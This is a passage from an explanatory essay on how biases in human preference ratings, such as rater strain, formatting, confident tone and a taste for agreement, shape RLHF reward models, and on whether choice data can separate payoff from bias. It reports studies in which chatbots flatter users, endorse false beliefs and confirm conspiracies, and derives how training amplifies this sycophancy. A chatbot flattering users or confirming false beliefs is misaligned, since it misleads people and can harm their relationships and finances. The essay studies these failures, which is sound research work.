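Suppose raters who are not strained prefer the comforting answer 50% of the time (p₀), 20% of ratings come from strained raters (f), and strain raises their preference for that answer by 15 percentage points (δ). The comforting answer then wins 53% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry learner scores it 0.12 higher than it otherwise would. Collecting more labels would not remove this shift, because strain has changed the average preference. The shift would remain if each rater became strained independently, as long as strain pushed most of them in the same direction. If strain made half of them want more comfort and the other half equally impatient with it, δ would average out to zero.

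Shared working conditions also make the developer's estimate less precise, which is a separate problem but easy to confuse with this one. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. This correlation does not change the size of the 3-point shift.

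Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. The values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little from people who compare answers. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validation should grow with their exposure to distressing material, but only companies with individual rater records can check this. Outsiders can test whether chatbots offer the most validation in answers about grief or crisis and no more than usual in answers about neutral subjects. That pattern would be weak evidence, because a company might have designed its chatbot to do this. Labels that stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in the prompts, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

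### Length, layout and confidence

The evidence that presentation affects ratings is much better. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that most of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the method's gains. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, from the same year, Tom Hosking and colleagues had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones. Raters were less likely to spot factual errors in the more assertive ones.

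The largest recent evidence on layout comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes that picked a winner. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a score for each of 116 chatbots and terms for differences between the two answers in formatting, length and language. The chatbot scores account for any stable difference in quality, so the estimates do not simply reflect better chatbots using more bold text. The last column below converts the odds into a win rate for two answers that would otherwise split the vote evenly.

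| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Win rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

These are associations, and the features tend to occur together. The estimate for bold text was 27% when analyzed on its own, 19% when other kinds of formatting were included, and about 11% when length and language were also included. Voters did not favor either position on the screen; the first answer won 49.94% of the time.

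Each effect is small, but a chatbot that formats heavily benefits in vote after vote. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48. The adjustment may remove payoff along with bias, because bold text can help a reader find the answer and a long answer may be long because it is complete. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better, and the team recommends publishing both rankings.

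Some influences on ratings aren't visible in the text of an answer. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper by the website's makers, warns that voters may favour the chatbot that responds faster and that some may not read both answers carefully. The preference for longer answers also appears in speech, which has no headings or bold type, so layout can't fully explain it. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, human judges favoured longer responses, with a length bias of 12.9% on the benchmark's measure.

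Using language models instead of people to judge answers, as many developers now do, may strengthen these leanings. The language models that judged the same spoken conversations favored length by 17.3%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five language models chose the answer with headings, bullets and bold text 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The human comparison used only 30 pairs of answers, so the smallest gap is about five pairs.

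A confident tone is more worrying than layout because readers may take it as a sign that an answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this concern beyond English. People may rely on an answer without rating it highly, but a rater who can't check the facts has little besides tone to judge by.

People sometimes prefer answers with a warm tone, but not always. *HumT DumT* (2025) studied how human-like the answers in preference datasets sound. In ordinary chat, the chosen answers were more human-like than the rejected ones, and an answer that opened with "Sure, I can help with that!" could be chosen over one that went straight to the point. But when annotators compared ordinary answers with those from a model trained to sound less human, many preferred the less human-like answers and called them clearer and less wordy, while others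 liked the friendliness of the ordinary ones.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, provided early evidence that human ratings reward it. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed in each of about 15,000 human comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, for example in truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's stated views. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of which answer people had chosen, with the other features held equal. In a separate test, people chose between a truthful correction of a misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually picked the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

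Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain that if most of the chosen answers in a dataset agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself. Further training can then amplify the flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

A chatbot can also flatter users without endorsing any factual claim, by telling them that they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 chatbots did this, then tested how it affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In response to requests for personal advice, about 87% of the chatbots' explicit verdicts endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, compared with 39% of humans' explicit verdicts. These figures exclude most of the responses,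 because they gave no explicit verdict.

In the main experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their life, such as leaving a sibling off a party list, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They told both to stay polite and empathic. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

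Compared with those who had talked to the critical version, users of the flattering version

- rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher
- were more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points
- felt more in the right, by 1.03 points
- were less willing to repair the conflict, by 0.49 points.

The repair measure combined willingness to apologise, to do something to make things better and to change something about oneself. Adjusting for participants' traits, such as personality and attitudes to AI, changes the figures only slightly. The 2025 preprint reports adjusted effects of 0.38 for quality, 0.51 for returning and −0.51 for repair.

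Each participant met only one chatbot, so the experiment recorded no choices between the two, but we can roughly estimate how they would compare. The reported standard error implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random user of the flattering version would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59% of the time. From comparisons like these, a Bradley-Terry learner would score the flattering version about 0.36 higher.

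The other two experiments used written scenarios from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked four cases in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read a reply that sided either with or against them. Flattering replies raised their sense of being right by about 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 1.5 and 1.0 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

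Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. A friendlier style didn't change the effect either. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. A high rating from someone who knowingly wanted comfort and got it is good evidence of payoff, because they received something they value. But if someone wants an outside opinion and mistakes a repetition of their own view for one, the extra credit they give the answer is a choice bias.

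The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, and they compared only an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. Some of the approving chatbot's higher ratings may therefore reflect dislike of the other, which condemned everything the user had done, fairly or not. The live experiment also had no independent verdict on who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The written scenarios had the forum's verdicts as an outside standard, but there the participants were judging someone else's quarrel.

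### Distorted beliefs and thumbs-up ratings

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what happens outside the laboratory, using 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A chat transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes:

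- Reality distortion potential, when the chatbot could give the user false beliefs. Failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.
- Value judgement distortion potential, when the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot. Asking its opinion now and then is mild, and trusting only its ethical guidance is severe.
- Action distortion potential, when the user hands over decisions that depend on their values. Asking whether to send a message now is mild, and outsourcing many decisions across different parts of life is severe.

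One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human grader's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

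Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the sample average. This held for all three kinds of potential and was consistent across subjects.

The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The share of thumbs up was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This is probably because the signs of the last two harms often included regret, so the user already knew that something had gone wrong. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know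 it is false, and they may be grateful for the help.

Users choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may differ from those who don't. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who comes looking for validation may approve of a long, friendly conversation whatever it contains. The comparison with the average therefore can't show that the distorting features themselves caused the thumbs up, though it suggests that most users did not find them off-putting.

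Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Many people would rather have someone else write a difficult message or decide whether a job is worth taking. The researchers do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. On this reading, a thumbs up could accurately show what the user wanted.

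Users' ratings seemed to favour disempowering replies, but the scores of an Anthropic reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither favoured such replies nor did much to discourage them. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the sets grew. The program that classified the replies was inconsistent, and the team warns that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

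### Losses and unwelcome preferences

A study can show that a rating rewarded something bad for the rater only if it has evidence, besides the rating, of how the rater fared. The work on layout has no such evidence. French voters favoured answers with more bold text, but nobody has measured whether those answers left them worse informed or wasted their time. A designer who dislikes bold text or friendly opening lines may train a chatbot to use fewer of them, but can't claim on this evidence to be correcting the raters' mistake.

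Confident tone is different because the answer can be checked against the facts. A rater who looks for errors but misses them because the answer sounds sure has failed by their own standard. Their label is biased even if the designer wants only what the rater wants. The missed error reduces welfare only if someone relies on it, and a paid rater usually moves on to the next comparison without doing so.

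In the flattery experiments, people became more confident that they were right about conduct that outsiders had judged wrong, and less willing to make amends. A missing apology first harms the person who was owed it. The user may later lose a friend, but the experiments measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not what happened to the friendships. The results give a strong moral reason to object to flattery and a plausible but unproven reason to think that it harms the user who enjoys it.

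The best evidence that ratings can reward answers that harm users comes from Claude users who acted on false beliefs. A summary of about 50 such cases describes people who cut off relationships, sent accusing messages or lost money because of conspiracies that Claude had confirmed. Most of them continued to believe the conspiracies. In the feedback sample, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs earned more thumbs up than average. A language model wrote the summary, and some of these people might have done the same without a chatbot. But the losses it describes would be bad for almost anyone, whatever a designer prefers.

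Deference is harder to classify. If a user lets Claude write a message to an estranged brother, sends it and is still glad a month later, the thumbs up was right. In that case, a designer who wishes people would write their own letters is expressing a taste. Another user in the study sent a message that Claude had drafted and then said "it wasn't me". Both users might well have given their drafts a thumbs up before sending them.

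## Whether choice data can separate payoff from bias

A man who watches videos until one in the morning may love them, or he may want to sleep and be unable to stop. We can't tell which from his viewing record, because it shows only his decision score. A fuller record might distinguish the two cases, since a man who wants to sleep will probably also set alarms and delete the app.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't separate payoff from bias using behaviour alone, however much of it the learner sees. They assume the learner can already predict what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would teach it nothing. It still has to divide this behaviour into a payoff function and what they call a planner, which turns payoffs into actions and contains all of the person's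 skill, ignorance and bias.

Many pairs produce the same behaviour. Here are four for the man with the videos:

| His payoff | His way of choosing |
|---|---|
| Videos are worth more to him than sleep | He picks the best option |
| Sleep is worth more to him than videos | He gives too much weight to the present moment |
| Videos are the worst thing he could do | He reliably picks the worst option |
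| Nothing makes any difference to him | He follows a fixed routine |

If he also deletes the app on Sundays, the explanation in the first row still fits his choices as long as he enjoys deleting apps on Sundays. In general, any payoff function fits his choices when it is paired with a planner that ignores payoffs and does whatever the man does.

This ambiguity can reverse the order of the options, unlike the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose r is the payoff function with the largest gap, M, between the best and worst courses of action. If a system falls short of the best payoff by x under r, it falls short by M − x under the opposite payoff function, −r, because the best and worst change places. One of these two losses must be at least M/2. Behaviour rules out neither r nor −r, so a system with only behavioural data can't guarantee a loss below M/2, which is half of the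 worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

If a pair fits the man's behaviour, applying its planner to its payoffs gives his actions, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A trivial pair can come very close to that minimum. It uses the description to assign a payoff of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the highest number. This needs only a line or two of code beyond the description, and it treats him as perfectly rational at every moment of his life. A pair that assigns −1 to whatever he does, with a planner that picks the lowest number, is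 about as short.

Most people would find it more reasonable to think that he wants sleep but has weak self-control. That pair also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the pair longer to describe, though they offer this as a conjecture and their evidence is indirect. For example, psychologists know that an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, but they would also have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Judgments about someone's mistakes therefore seem to depend partly on who is judging, which can't be learned from the behaviour itself.

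The problem of reversed payoffs doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we put a minus sign in front of every payoff in the reasonable pair and have the planner treat each payoff as its opposite, the behaviour stays the same and the program barely grows. So even if the reasonable pair were the shortest, simplicity would give a learner almost no reason to prefer it to one in which the man hates everything he appears to love.

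A critic could object that the same argument would count against Occam's razor in physics, where it works well. Physicists also divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they could do so trivially. But a trivial division that predicts equally well does little harm if a physicist only wants predictions. The division matters more for an assistant, which discards the planner and pursues the payoffs by better means. Two pairs that predict all the same behavior from the man can therefore imply completely different actions for the assistant.

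### Bidding for chocolate

Armstrong illustrates the problem with an auction in which bidders do best by offering exactly what the item is worth to them. Before each sale, the auctioneer reads out a random number, either 60 or 0. The auctioneer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". One bidder makes these offers:

| Number read out | Milk chocolate | Dark chocolate |
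|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

A psychologist would probably call this anchoring bias, meaning that an irrelevant number pulls the bidder's offer toward it. On this account, milk chocolate is worth €40 to the bidder and dark chocolate €30, and the anchor moves each offer by €10. But a perfectly rational bidder would make the same offers if they got €10 worth of enjoyment from naming a price closer to the number they had just heard.

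The bidder might even prefer dark chocolate. Suppose dark is worth €40 to them and milk €30, but the word "sweet" adds €10 to their offers and "sour" subtracts €10. With the anchor's effect included, the four offers are again €50, €40, €30 and €20.

How an assistant should bid on this person's behalf depends on which account is true. If the anchor biases the bids, the assistant should ignore the number and offer €40 for milk chocolate. If the bidder enjoys echoing numbers, the assistant should offer €50 after hearing 60. If the words are misleading the bidder, the assistant should be willing to pay more for dark chocolate.

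An obvious test is to let the bidder choose the number. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias might ask for the price they already had in mind, so that the anchor has no effect. Someone who enjoys echoing numbers might ask for 0, so that they can enjoy naming a low price. But if the bidder asks for the price they had in mind, a defender of the rational account can say that the bidder also enjoys hearing their own valuation read out. This sounds absurd only because we already believe that people want money, treat one euro like another and don't have odd pleasures of this kind. Those beliefs are true, but the learner can't infer them from the bids.

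### Writing biases into the model

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which payoffs are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote some of these assumptions into a program. It allows people to have false beliefs and to give too much weight to the present. Each possible person in the model has:

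- a payoff for each option
- beliefs about the world, such as the probability that a shop is open
- a discount rate k, so that a payoff d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value
- a type, which is consistent, naive (expecting to stick to today's plans) or sophisticated (foreseeing their own temptations)
- a choice precision β.

The program starts with a range of possible people and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those who would likely have acted as the observed person did.

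In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1. The doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. The café is better by 8 to 2. When she starts, the doughnut shop is five steps away and the café seven:

café: 2/8 + 6/9 ≈ 0.92

doughnut: 6/6 − 4/7 ≈ 0.43

She heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the scores are

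café: 2/3 + 6/4 ≈ 2.17

doughnut: 6 − 4/2 = 4

and she goes in. Her route is revealing because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would probably have gone there. A sophisticated person with the same payoffs would take a longer road to the café that avoids the temptation.

The program can therefore conclude that someone prefers the option they choose less often. In a set of three trips, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long road to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version that did not model present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

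Evans and colleagues compared these results with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the café. They were about evenly divided, so the program's results resembled theirs mainly in being uncertain. A separate test with 120 people gave clearer support. These judges had already seen the walker choose the café twice, and they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a route like Alice's. Other participants, who knew nothing about the walker and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open. The three kinds of explanation that the program ranked as most plausible were also the participants' top three.

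Agreement with human judges shows only that the program makes assumptions like theirs, which could be false. The program can detect only the biases its designers included in its model. If they left out flattery and Alice always chose the café with the more flattering waiter, the program would have to count the flattery as payoff or noise.

When a learner knows someone's bias, the bias can make that person's behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

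### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes the student has present bias might infer that they enjoy writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

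Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half also acted partly at random. A neural network learned how each kind of person turned rewards into movements. They then used the network to infer unknown rewards and measured how much true reward a robot could collect by pursuing the inferred ones.

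The method needed two assumptions to work. The first was that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, although real people often have different habits for different tasks. The second took one of two forms. In one version, the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, it was given none, but the network was first trained to imitate a perfectly rational person and then adjusted to fit the data.

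| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| It knows the rewards on most tasks | 90% |
| People are close to rational | 85–86% |
| People are rational apart from random noise | 80% |
| People are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Only that people plan consistently | −4% to 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. A network that starts without a model of rational behaviour can predict the person's movements without learning anything useful about their rewards.

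Flexibility also reduced performance in some cases. With perfectly rational people, a learner that used an exact planning formula obtained 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the networks. The exact formula also did better with people who were prone to temptation but not noisy. With people who were rational apart from random noise, however, it obtained only 9%. These were simulated people in small grids. Better networks would narrow the gap, but they would still need an assumption that links behaviour to rewards.

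### Decisions under uncertainty

Sometimes a fairly modest assumption is enough to identify what someone values exactly. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of missing one. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is the better choice when

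(1 − c)q > c(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c

The doctor therefore treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is above c and sends the rest home. A doctor whose threshold is 10% has a c of 0.1 and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

This works only if the doctor faces uncertain cases. If every test were conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would then treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, so nobody could learn from their choices how they weigh the two mistakes.

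Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions a learner needs. To find c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 185 decisions locate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are only a tenth as common, it takes 1,845.

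The learner can sometimes find c even when the doctor isn't perfectly rational. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores every other test. If the learner is given this information, it can recalculate each patient's q from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. Without information about which tests the doctor ignores, it can still find c under some further technical conditions, but halving the error then takes roughly four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. However, if the only assumption is that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible ones, with nothing specified about what kind of mistakes the doctor might make, even unlimited data will not determine c.

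The method assumes that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out a doctor who wants to get diagnoses wrong. It also assumes that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the doctor judges them correctly from whatever evidence they use. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk is 10% because the doctor believes it is 30%. The doctor's true c is 0.3, but the learner will infer 0.1 and greatly overestimate how much the doctor worries about missed heart attacks.

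### What people compare in two clips

False beliefs cause a similar problem when people compare two recordings of a robot's behaviour. Christiano's team assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher total reward. Most people would presumably prefer the clip of the car that escaped.

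Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the most reward that anyone could collect from that point onward. The speeding car has high regret because it began in a safe position and ended in a terrible one.

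If people choose between clips by total reward, their choices may also leave the best behaviour unclear, however many comparisons are collected. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. If we add 2 points to every step, it gains 1 point per step instead. The totals of all clips of the same length rise equally, so people who compare totals would make the same choices, but the van now does best if it never arrives. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons always determine the best behaviour when they are based on regret, but sometimes don't when they are based on total reward.

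To find out which theory fits real people, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game, told them what each event was worth in dollars, and had them compare pairs of clips. After the researchers removed workers who had misunderstood the game, 50 people and 1,812 comparisons remained. The average prediction error, measured as log loss, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. The advantage of regret is modest, since it typically gave the clip people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for the coin. With plenty of data, both theories led to nearly perfect driving, but with little data regret did so more often.

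Regret assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful for the tasks where people most need a machine's help. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead suggest that people add up the reward in the clip and whatever reward they expect to follow it:

bootstrapped return = total reward in the clip + V(end)

Here V is the person's own expectation, which may be wrong. Defining V this way lets a learner separate what the person wants from what they mistakenly believe. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure but wrongly thinks that a robot leaving one side of the map reappears on the other.

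Suppose the map is a corridor of seven squares. The treasure, worth 10, is in square 7, each step costs 1, and the robot is in square 2. In clip A the robot moves one step left, to square 1. In clip B it moves two steps right, to square 4. The person believes that one more step left from square 1 would bring the robot out at the treasure:

clip A: −1 + (10 − 1) = 8

clip B: −2 + (10 − 3) = 5

They choose A. With a correct map, they would expect the robot to need six more steps from square 1. A would then score −1 + (10 − 6) = 3, and they would choose B.

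A learner that uses regret has a map that includes the wall at the left end of the corridor, and it assumes that the person knows about the wall. After many such choices, it infers that something valuable is at the left end and sends the robot there. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choices to a high expectation, V, at square 1, with no reward in the square itself. It then plans with the correct map and sends the robot right, to the treasure.

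The learner can tell reward from expectation by comparing clips that end in the same place. Suppose the robot starts in square 3. One clip takes it through squares 2 and 1 and back to 2. Another takes it through squares 4 and 3 to 2. Both clips take three steps and end in square 2, so the person's expectations about what happens next cancel out. The person will prefer the first clip if square 1 contains a reward, but will be indifferent if they only think of square 1 as a shortcut.

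Marklund and Van Roy tested whether choice data can separate payoff from bias by simulating two people who had the same goal on a five-by-five grid but different beliefs about its edges. The learner recovered nearly the same rewards from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips. Comparing only clips that ended in the same square made learning faster.

Their method requires people to judge clips in the way it assumes. If people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the map, none of the three theories recovers what they want. Knox's experiment is good evidence that people look beyond the total reward in a clip, but it doesn't by itself show whether they use regret or bootstrapped return. The method also offers little help with ordinary chatbot comparisons. Two answers about a burn leave the user in different situations, so the rater's expectations don't cancel. If a rater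 wrongly believes that butter heals burns, their choice reveals only the sum of what they want and what they expect.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a learner cannot work out payoffs from behaviour alone. They see "no reason for despair", because a few weak assumptions might be enough to learn the rest from data. The strangest pairs of payoff and bias are easy to dismiss. A learner can reject the hypothesis that a man reliably picks whatever is worst for him by assuming only that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute.

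Deciding between two ordinary accounts is much harder, such as whether a man loves videos or can't stop watching them. He is roughly rational on both accounts, so assuming rough rationality doesn't separate them. Asking him doesn't avoid the problem, because what he says is also behaviour. "I wish I had gone to bed" is evidence of a bias only if people usually mean such remarks and don't merely enjoy complaining. That is a reasonable assumption about most people, and a designer who relies on it can state it so that others can challenge it.

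A designer who leaves biases out of the model still makes an assumption about how people choose. The unbiased-payoff assumption pairs every payoff function with the same planner, which picks the better option except for errors that cancel out. This needs the same kind of defence as the assumption that people give in to temptation, and when people watch videos late at night, it is the harder of the two to defend.

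## What happens when a system is trained on biased choices

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. The chatbot could agree, or it could explain that muscle can't turn into fat. Suppose, as in the earlier medical example, that the correction has a payoff of 1, the agreeing answer has a payoff of 0, and raters have a bias of 1.5 toward agreement. Raters then choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher than the correction. The chatbot is then trained to maximize this score.

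### From labels to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a lean in the labels becomes a change in behaviour. For a question that contains a false belief, they sort the chatbot's possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Their measure of rater bias uses only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. It is the average log odds that raters choose the endorsing answer:

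B = average of ln[P(endorsing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

The average weights each pair by how often the base policy would produce it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, B equals the reward gap, which is the average learned reward of endorsing answers minus that of correcting ones. In the muscle example, B is 0.5.

If the model fits imperfectly, the reward gap is still at least

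B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

where ε is the average error in the predicted win rates and every win rate lies between δ and 1 − δ. With win rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the correction is 0.22, so a B of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28.

The gap B can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine tenths of the endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth are so grovelling that they lose 99% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09.

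This bias is towards whatever view the user holds. Raters may favour agreement with someone who thinks a tax is too high and also with someone who thinks it is too low, so collecting equal numbers of questions from both sides doesn't cancel the bias. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They have not tested this, but it would matter for chatbots that learn from users' own ratings.

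### From a reward gap to behaviour

Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the base policy

where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The exact solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(λ × reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. From this, Shapira and colleagues prove that the frequency of any behaviour changes by

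Cov(behaviour, e^(λ × reward)) / average of e^(λ × reward)

with both quantities calculated over the base policy's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to get more weight.

Suppose the base policy endorses the false belief about muscle 30% of the time. The odds of endorsement are then 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5λ):

λ = 1: 0.429 × 1.65 = 0.71, or 41% of answers

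λ = 4: 0.429 × 7.39 = 3.17, or 76% of answers

Raters picked the endorsing answer only 62% of the time when they saw both kinds, so at λ = 4 the chatbot favours it more strongly than they did. With a correction's reward defined as zero, the average learned reward rises from 0.15 to 0.38, while the average payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.24. A developer who tracks only the reward will think training is going well.

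The same training would have helped if the raters had not been biased. Corrections would then have scored 1 higher than endorsements, and endorsement would have fallen from 30% to 14% at λ = 1 and to less than 1% at λ = 4. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also describes RLHF as an exponential reweighting, which improves quality when the reward is right and can amplify the error when the reward is wrong.

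When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately

λ × p(1 − p) × reward gap

where p is the base policy's rate of endorsement. At λ = 0.1 this gives 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.5, or about one percentage point. Endorsement rises if endorsing answers score higher on average and falls if they score lower.

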